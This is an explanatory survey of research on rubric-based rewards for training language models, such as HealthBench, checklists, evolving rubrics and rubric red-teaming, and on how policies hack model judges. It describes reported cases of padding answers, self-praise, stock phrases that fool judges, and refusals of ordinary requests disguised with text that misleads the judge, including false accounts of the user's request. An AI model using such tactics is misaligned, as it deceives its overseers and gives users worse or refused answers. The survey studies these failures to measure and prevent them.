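Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, assembled about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both using a reference answer for each prompt. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per prompt. In one example, a doctor asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but one criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 over the first four hours, because correcting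 the acidity too fast is risky.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using 16 outputs per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared the weighted sum above with a method in which the judge saw the whole rubric and gave each output a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better. It produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over training with a judge that gave ratings without a rubric. So the best-known result for rubric rewards doesn't use the weighted sum. The single rating also takes one judge call per output instead of seven or eight.

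HealthBench is a set of rubrics for 5,000 health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. They wrote about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation. Some criteria describe harmful advice and subtract points, so a model can score below zero.

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The rubric runs used the single rating.

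| Training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the plain rating by 12 points. Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric accounted for nearly eight of those points, and turning the reference into criteria added the other four. A rubric written without a reference was only 0.3 points better than a judge given a reference but no rubric. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the rubric's writer knew about the right answer, and less from splitting the judgment into parts.

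GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect biases in its scoring. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because its questions have definite answers.

Changing the details of the rubrics had modest effects. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because models are bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make. The wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed. They instruct the rubric's writer to begin medical pitfalls with phrases such as "Does not mention", but the formula counts a met criterion in the answer's favor. A judge that took such a pitfall literally would reward an answer for leaving out a warning.

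### Is a correct answer just a rubric with one criterion?

Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of their rubric reward formula. If the rubric has a single criterion with weight 1, and a program checks it by comparing the answer with a key, the formula gives the ordinary pass/fail reward.

The algebra is right, but in the formula $c_j$ records whether the output meets the criterion, and training has only the judge's verdict on that. The verdict is almost always correct when a program compares a number with 77. When a model decides whether an answer "explains" why a partial dose is safer, the verdict is wrong whenever the model misreads the answer or applies a looser standard than the author intended.

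Suppose the judge gets each criterion wrong with probability $e$, at random. An output with a true score of $r$ then gets, on average,

$$(1-2e)\,r+e$$

At $e=0.1$, the gap between two answers' scores shrinks by a fifth, but the better answer still scores higher on average. Individual scores become fairly unreliable, because with 7.5 criteria the judge would mark a whole rubric correctly less than half the time.

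A judge's errors are unlikely to be random. If it tends to favor confident answers in doubtful cases, it will do so on every prompt, and the policy can learn to sound confident. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes strong dependence on the verifier's quality as the drawback of extending rubrics beyond verifiable tasks.

For some criteria, the correct verdict is unclear. Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion, and a more accurate model judge can't settle those cases. The formula extends RLVR to new tasks, but the rewards are as reliable as those in RLVR only for criteria that a program could check.

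### Who writes the criteria

Experts are expensive, so one way to save money is to have them write a single rubric for a whole task. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at the investment company Vanguard, where a model rewrites customers' questions into better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the names and dates in the question. Before training, they checked that the judge's scores agreed with expert grades it hadn't seen.

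Their reward combined this rubric with a program's measure of the search results. It also gave GRPO much more to learn from than a pass/fail reward, because outputs that all fail can still get different scores. Rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for the pass/fail reward. A good search query has the same few qualities whatever the question is, but the qualities of good medical advice depend on the question. When Gunjal and colleagues applied four general criteria to every prompt, the results were worse than with a separate rubric for each prompt.

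Models can write rubrics for thousands of prompts, and the HealthBench results above suggest that with a good reference answer they do about as well as physicians. Without a reference answer, a model has to rely on what it learned in training. DR-Rubric, a method from the social media company Xiaohongshu and Fudan University, has the model research the question first. In an example from 机器之心's *NeurIPS 2026｜小红书 × 复旦大学用DR-Rubric为开放式强化学习构建评分标准* (2026), the model is asked how much sugar to eat per day. It looks up the official advice, finds that the answer depends on which kinds of sugar count, and writes criteria that test whether an answer makes that distinction. On several benchmarks, training on researched rubrics worked better than training on the benchmarks' own rubrics.

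The cheapest option is to let the model being trained supply its own standard. *Compute as Teacher* merges the model's attempts into a reference and draws at least five equally weighted criteria from it. On HealthBench, training with these criteria worked about as well as training with the physicians' criteria for two of the three models tested. For all three, it worked better than training with a judge that only compared each attempt with the merged reference. GPT-4o marked the answers in both training and testing, a weakness these results share with those of Gunjal and colleagues.

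The paper's own example shows how undemanding self-written criteria can be. For a user with mildly raised blood pressure, the criteria call for an answer that acknowledges the symptoms, suggests changes to diet and exercise, recommends seeing a doctor, avoids a definite diagnosis and is empathetic. The answer "I'm sorry you're feeling unwell. Try eating better and exercising more, and see your doctor" would get full marks on all five, although it gives the user almost no information.

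### Checklists against reward models

An off-the-shelf reward model already improves conversation a lot, so rubrics need to offer something more. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They generated checklists, which are rubrics made of yes-or-no questions, for 130,000 real requests to chatbots.

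A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote each checklist by reading several responses of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. This worked better overall than writing the checklist from the request alone. The same model then graded each response 25 times on every item, from 0 to 100, and the grades were averaged. If a program could test an item exactly, such as whether a response contains a given word, the program's result was averaged with the model's grade.

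Instead of using GRPO, the researchers sampled two responses per request, kept the pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring response. For the other runs, they chose the preferred response using either a reward model or the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. FollowBench and InFoBench test whether responses satisfy explicit requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval cover general requests, with scores corrected for style and length, respectively.

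| Source of preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The title claims more than these results support. Checklists were best at getting a model to follow every part of a request, and they were the only method that improved scores on every benchmark. But the better reward model did better on general conversation, which is closer to the open-ended tasks that RLVR can't be used for. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with keyword rewards, rubrics also scored slightly below a reward model for all three models.

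The comparison with the plain judge is more favourable, since the same judge produced better results on all four benchmarks when it had a checklist. Grading the responses took eight high-end GPUs about four days, whereas training took three hours.

### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once every output in a group meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score and no longer affects training. The policy may also develop new faults that the rubric's author never saw.

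Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, update the rubrics while training an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria from the results. These stay in use throughout.
2. At each step, GPT-4.1 compares the policy's latest reports on a question and writes new criteria. Some reward useful facts that only some of the reports found. Others penalise shared bad habits, such as copying passages from sources to make the citations look accurate.
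3. GPT-4.1-mini gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion.
4. The program drops the new criteria on which all the reports got the same mark, and keeps a limited number of those with the widest spread of marks.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research at 64.9. The changing criteria account for only part of this gain. In a separate comparison, a run with only the initial criteria finished up to two points lower, although the gap was still growing. Basing the criteria on web searches also helped a little. After 500 steps, fixed rubrics raised the average by 2.0 points when GPT-4.1 wrote them with search results, and by 0.9 when it wrote them without.

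Most of the improvement doesn't depend on having a stronger model write and score the criteria. When Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model, did both, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the two GPT models.

Another approach keeps the criteria fixed but introduces them gradually. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) first trained models to write stories using one criterion at a time, such as a coherent plot. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. They therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. A frozen copy of the starting model compares outputs in pairs, and an output's reward for each criterion is the share of comparisons it wins.

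With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and three professional annotators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Its HealthBench score rose by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% with a fixed general rubric and 13.5% with a separate rubric for each prompt. The curriculum used only 13 general criteria, but the team derived them from HealthBench's own rubrics, so they suited the test unusually well.

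Changing the criteria doesn't guarantee steady progress. In DR-Rubric, the trained policy wrote the rubrics for its next round of training, and the policy's average over six benchmarks fell from 60.8 to 60.2, then rose to 61.2. 机器之心 reports that with further rounds, actual performance could collapse while rewards kept rising.

### Can generated rubrics resist a dishonest answer?

Good benchmark scores after training don't show what a rubric would reward if the policy searched for its weaknesses. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested this with 169 questions that push for a definite conclusion when the documents supplied don't support one. The honest response is to explain why. For each question, the team prepared an honest answer and a list of claims that the documents don't justify. The test has four steps:

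1. A language model reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric worth 100 points.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. A smaller Claude model scores this answer and the honest one against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the answer from step 2 against the list of unjustified claims.

The rubric fails if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. In one case, the question required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the documents reported no trials on preventing infection. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave 20 points for answering "0.0%", reasoning that no trials meant no effect, and 15 more for showing no uncertainty. The dishonest answer scored 100 and the honest one 36.

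The team compared rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the questions. The failure rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 hard questions, which the team selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rate ranged from 36% to 98%. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64% of the hard questions, and rubrics from seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues think that specific criteria can show an attacker which false claims will score points. Telling three of the models to reward faithfulness to the evidence reduced their failure rates on the hard questions, but only to between 22% and 49%.

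Rubrics written directly from the lists of unjustified claims never failed on the hard questions, which suggests that the failures came from the generated rubrics rather than from the idea of scoring such answers with a rubric. The final check used the same lists, however, so this result isn't independent proof that the list-based rubrics are sound.

Failure rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model, keeping the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT model.

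The attacker also had the advantage of reading the rubric, which a policy in training can't do. In a less adversarial test, a model wrote five answers to each of 18 hard questions without seeing the rubric. None of its answers was honest for five of the questions, but for each of the other 13, the generated rubric gave the highest score to an honest answer. That is encouraging, but picking the best of five is very mild optimisation, equivalent to a KL divergence of about 0.8. Nobody trained a model in these experiments, so they don't show how often a policy would find the same weaknesses by trial and error.

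### The case for criteria that people can read

The main argument for rubrics is that people can read and correct them, and this holds even for the ivermectin rubric. Anyone who reads it can see that one line treats missing evidence as evidence of no effect, and can delete that line. If a reward model had learned the same mistake, a developer would see only a higher score.

Readable criteria are also easy to correct during a project. Viswanathan and colleagues noticed in early runs that models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so they gave every checklist a criterion requiring a direct answer without off-topic material.

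A written standard also gives experts something specific to approve or reject, and some evidence suggests that it makes a model's judgments agree more with theirs. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 health answers that clinicians had approved and had a model write a worse version of each. Judge models of every size picked the approved answer more often when given a rubric, and the smaller ones improved most. Again, rubrics written with a reference answer helped more than those written without one.

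Reading the criteria can achieve less than supporters sometimes claim. The medical training set in *Rubrics as Rewards* contains about 155,000 criteria. At ten seconds each, a doctor would need some 430 hours to read them. A company could pay for that, but a small research team probably couldn't. Reading a criterion also doesn't show how leniently the judge will apply it, and missing criteria are much harder to spot than wrong ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that policies trained with the standard recipe exploit such gaps.

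## What happens when a model is trained against a model judge

A policy trained on rubrics learns only from the judge's verdicts, not from the rubrics themselves, so it can earn reward by meeting the criteria or by writing answers that the judge wrongly passes. In 2026, researchers at Scale AI compared training with a weak judge and a strong one, a team at Tsinghua and two other universities planted known biases in a judge, and a team at Meta and Yale compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. All three teams found reward hacking, but they measured it mostly with other models, which makes some of their results hard to interpret.

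### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. They compared two runs in each subject that differed only in the judge. One used GPT-4o-mini, as Gunjal and colleagues had done, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI.

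A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the judges' verdicts. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors favoured the policy, and in science it wrongly passed about one criterion in five.

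Every 25 steps, the team looked at newly earned credit, meaning criteria that the training judge now marked as met but hadn't at the previous checkpoint. They defined the exploitation rate as

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

| Judge in training | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
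| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two thirds of the new credit went to things the whole panel agreed weren't in the answers. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points, so using a more capable policy didn't prevent the problem.

The rate makes the damage look worse than it was, partly because of how it is defined. The judge's verdict on a borderline criterion can flip and create new credit even when the answer has barely changed. Real improvements also become rarer as training goes on, so errors can make up a growing share of new credit without becoming more common. The panel still scored the policy trained with the weak judge higher at the end than at the start. Its medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 about halfway through training, then slipped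 to 0.36.

Results were similar on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Training against the weak judge raised the score from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, but the score fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper gives 25%). Training against the strong judge raised the score to 31.9%, and it stayed close to that.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases. In 36% of them, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, it had credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. For example, a judge might accept "leave some time between doses" for the criterion "Advises waiting at least four hours between doses". The strong judge made about a seventh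 as many errors as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions across the three types.

### The self-internalization gap

Running three large models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. Their self-internalization gap measures how far the policy's ordinary answers are from those it would write if it could see the rubric. It works as follows:

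1. A program puts the rubric in the policy's prompt, and the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. The program calculates the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers with the rubric in the prompt.
3. It removes the rubric and calculates the average again for the same answers.
4. It subtracts the average with the rubric from the average without it.

For a prompt $x$ with rubric $C$ and an answer $o$ of $|o|$ tokens, the gap is

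$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(o\mid x,C)}\right]$$

If the averages are −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.4. A gap of zero would mean that seeing the rubric doesn't change how the policy answers.

The answers written with the rubric are a useful target because they score well. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's answers 0.75 when the model was given the rubric and 0.25 when it wasn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. So the model could already write answers that met most of the criteria, and training mainly had to teach it to predict the criteria.

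In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In both runs with the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through, within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. The training judge's score kept rising until about the end, so it did not indicate when to stop. But the benefit of stopping at the right time was fairly small. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the training judge's score lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the panel's reward, compared with at most 0.13% when choosing by the gap.

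The gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it only measures progress towards answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though the panel's other ratings suggest that the answers were getting worse.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

For that run, the panel compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged the same answers without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%. These are the average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7:

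| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same three models made both comparisons, so an unreliable judge can't explain the reversal. Training with a strong judge still helped. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, but by 0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science with the strong one.

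Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to what the rubrics reward. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding something carried 8.6%, and less than half of that was for correctness. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

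With weights like these, adding doubtful sentences can raise an answer's expected score. Suppose an answer has no errors so far, and another sentence has a 20% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5% of the rubric and a 20% chance of being false. Criteria on correctness carry 3.6% of the weight. Even if the judge catches every false statement, the sentence gains 1.0 percentage points on average and loses only 0.7. Once the answer has failed the criteria on correctness, further false statements don't lower its score.

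The measurements roughly fit this account. Among answers to the same question, those that met more inclusion criteria made more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false didn't change. The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from the extra length. This is only a correlation, since the team didn't train another policy on rubrics that gave more weight to avoiding faults. On HealthBench, where criteria for avoiding faults carry 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, and judges without the rubric preferred the original in 57% of the cases that had a clear winner under both methods. That supports the explanation, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

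The judges "without the rubric" still had written instructions to rate the five qualities in the table and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Instructions that stressed thoroughness might have produced a smaller reversal. The comparison shows that a policy can do very well by one reasonable standard while getting worse by another. Doctors would have to decide which standard is closer to what patients need.

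Medical and science experts checked the panel's marking of individual criteria. The panel's members scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with the experts, which is within the range for agreement between human graders. But the experts marked answers from GPT-4 models, not the long answers that the trained policies wrote, and they didn't check the overall ratings. Each configuration also had only one training run.

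### Planting a bias in the judge

An ordinary judge has many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) sorts these biases into 12 types. For example, judges often prefer longer answers regardless of quality, or the first of two answers. The biases that matter most in training are those towards features the policy controls, such as length, self-praise and format. A bias towards tidy headings does little harm when few answers have them, but a policy can learn to add them to every answer. The judges in the captioning experiments pushed policies towards very short captions, very long ones and ones that praised themselves.

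Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL, in which the researchers know the bias because they put it there. CHERRL uses two judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B. One scores the output against its rubric from 0 to 1. The other looks for a single feature and returns 1 if it finds it and 0 if not. The training reward is

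$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the first judge's score and $b$ is the second judge's verdict. If the feature is self-praise, a mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.6 gets 1.1 for praising itself, and a good answer with a clean score of 0.9 that doesn't gets only 0.9. Because the two parts are recorded separately, the researchers can see when the policy starts to chase the bonus.

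The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with explicit constraints. On each dataset, they tried four biases, one at a time: certain words, a tone of polite good wishes, self-praise, and a fixed output format.

They dated the onset of hacking to when the average bonus had passed a threshold and the feature was common among the highest-scoring outputs, both at the same time. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. The lowest bonus threshold was 0.08, which means at least 16% of outputs had the feature.

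The last column of the table gives HealthBench scores for models trained on HealthBench and IFBench scores for models trained on VerInstruct. IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Training data | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Task score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerInstruct | Untrained model | – | – | 31.7 |
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
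| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Untrained model | – | – | 42.8 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

Hacking began between steps 68 and 478, and every policy that hacked its reward scored lower on its task than the one trained without a planted bias. On IFBench, all three hacking policies scored below the untrained model. On HealthBench, the policies that exploited tone or particular words still scored slightly above it, so training had taught them something useful. Self-praise began last on both datasets but lowered scores the most.

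No hacking appeared in the other two settings, which paired the tone bias with VerInstruct and the format bias with HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect the features were too rare there for the policy to discover. For example, a model seldom ends narrowly specified text with good wishes. Longer runs might have given a different result.

Some of the damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a broader benchmark scored by a model judge. The policy trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a planted bias and 10.3 for the untrained model. Wang and colleagues think Arena-Hard's judge may also favor the habits the policy had learned.

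### Which flaw a policy finds first

The odds ratios in the table partly explain the different onsets. They come from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. Each ratio is the odds that a successful output has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20% of unsuccessful outputs contain self-praise, for example, a ratio of 0.53 means that about 12% of successful ones do. A feature that tends to accompany good work becomes more common as the policy improves, even without the bonus, while for one that tends to accompany bad work, the bonus must first outweigh the clean part of the reward.

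The pattern isn't exact. The tone bias on HealthBench took hold earlier than the word bias on VerInstruct despite having a slightly lower ratio, and six runs are too few to establish a rule. Larger bonuses also made the word bias on HealthBench take hold sooner, at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

Once hacking began, how fast it grew seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce the feature. The format bias grew slowest, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, whatever the size of the bonus. When Qwen3-4B was asked for each feature directly, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

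Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied flaws that judges already have. Some models that compare mathematics answers with a reference will accept an empty stock phrase as a correct answer. If the policy writes such a phrase with probability $p$, and the judge accepts it with probability $f$, then a training step with $N$ outputs gives it about

$$N\,p\,f$$

rewards, which they call its exposure. Suppose $N$ is 256. A phrase that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that the policy writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns only 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first phrase earlier even though the second fools the judge more often.

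In the main experiment, policies exploited a phrase in 12 runs, and the first phrase they exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. It was also the phrase the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a phrase that fools the judge may be the only rewarded output in its group. Under GRPO, this gives it an especially large advantage (+2.65 in a group of eight).

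Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy these phrases before training. Without this step, only 19 of 174,760 outputs contained any of them, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. This is fairly reassuring about bizarre loopholes in short runs, but less so about self-praise, which the policy in Zhang and colleagues' time-series experiment already produced before training.

### Judges that reason before scoring

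Making judges reason before they score should help if they fail because they read carelessly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a design from Gao and colleagues that puts a strong model in place of people. Their gold-standard judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores.

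The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold-standard judge's. The team used each judge to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

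Policies trained against non-reasoning judges over-optimised in the familiar way. Most eventually received the top score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the collapse. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

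With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then in a jump. On these scores alone, reasoning appeared to have solved the problem.

The team read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. In all of them, the policy declined an ordinary request and added text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as correct. The judge's instructions already included a warning about answers written to win a high score, and rewriting the instructions to target this strategy didn't help.

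The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on the harder general prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared outputs in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, just behind OpenAI's o3 on both. It also relied on text aimed at the judge, including false accounts of what the user had asked for. The other two policies trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge scored lower on this benchmark.

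Liu and colleagues also measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on a fixed set of answers. The table shows this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Agreement with gold-standard judge | Policies' gold-standard scores late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapse |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Collapse |
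| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation stage | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation stage | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to what would happen in training. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement and still led to reward hacking, so adding written criteria wasn't enough to prevent it. Judges trained to reason for about 43 tokens instead of 982 led to much more hacking, as measured by the gold-standard judge.

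Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reasoning of the gold-standard judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was essential. One likely reason is that a judge trained to reason like GPT-OSS-120B also picks up its blind spots, so an output that exploits them will score well with both. Other judges have flaws that GPT-OSS-120B doesn't share, and when a policy exploits those, its gold-standard score falls and reveals the hacking. If this explanation is right, policies trained against the reasoning judges still hacked the reward, but the experiment couldn't measure it.

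### When the measure of quality is also a model

Each team detected hacking mainly through disagreements between models. A disagreement is good evidence that at least one model is wrong, but agreement is much harder to interpret because the models may both be right or may share a weakness.

This affects the most reassuring result from Mahmoud and colleagues, that the strong judge's scores stayed close to the panel's. Their strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the same model that Liu and colleagues' policies learned to fool. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical and science runs lasted fewer than 500 steps and used a small KL penalty. In Liu and colleagues' runs, which had no KL penalty, the misleading outputs took at least 700 steps to emerge. The step counts aren't directly comparable because the number of outputs per step differed, but a good result in the shorter runs doesn't show that the judge would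 stay reliable in longer ones. A panel of models from three companies should be harder to fool than one model. However, the exploitation rate counts an error only if all three reject the credit, so it misses any answer that fools even one of them.

Models may also share a preference for text written by models. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compared sections of academic papers by human experts with versions written by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, and used the same two models as judges. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the combination of writer and judge, and a standard rubric didn't correct this. The test assumes that the experts' sections are better, which won't always be true. But if the judges are wrong in many of these cases, a policy could score better by moving away from good human writing.

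Some evidence doesn't depend on a model's opinion. In the CHERRL experiment, a program checks the IFBench answers, so the fall from 33.3 to 23.7 with the self-praise bias is real damage to the policy's ability to follow instructions. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used school mathematics problems, where the right answers are known, but hid those answers from the judges. The judges had to decide whether a solution looked correct, much as they would with an open-ended task. These are the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 steps, on problems it hadn't trained on:

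| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Training against the weakest judge nearly destroyed the policy's ability to solve the problems, while training against the best judge left it unchanged. Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as a faulty final sum, rather than obviously strange text. This small policy didn't clearly improve even when trained on the true answers, so the best judge isn't necessarily why it failed to improve. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 5.4 percentage points when trained on the true answers, but showed no clear gain with any of the judges.

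Training that relies partly on a model's judgments can also improve results that a program checks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined a rubric score, a model's overall score and program checks into one reward. IFBench scores rose for all four trained policies, for example from 29.4 to 35.9 for Qwen3-4B. The program checks in the reward cover requirements similar to IFBench's, such as length and format, so they may account for much of this gain.

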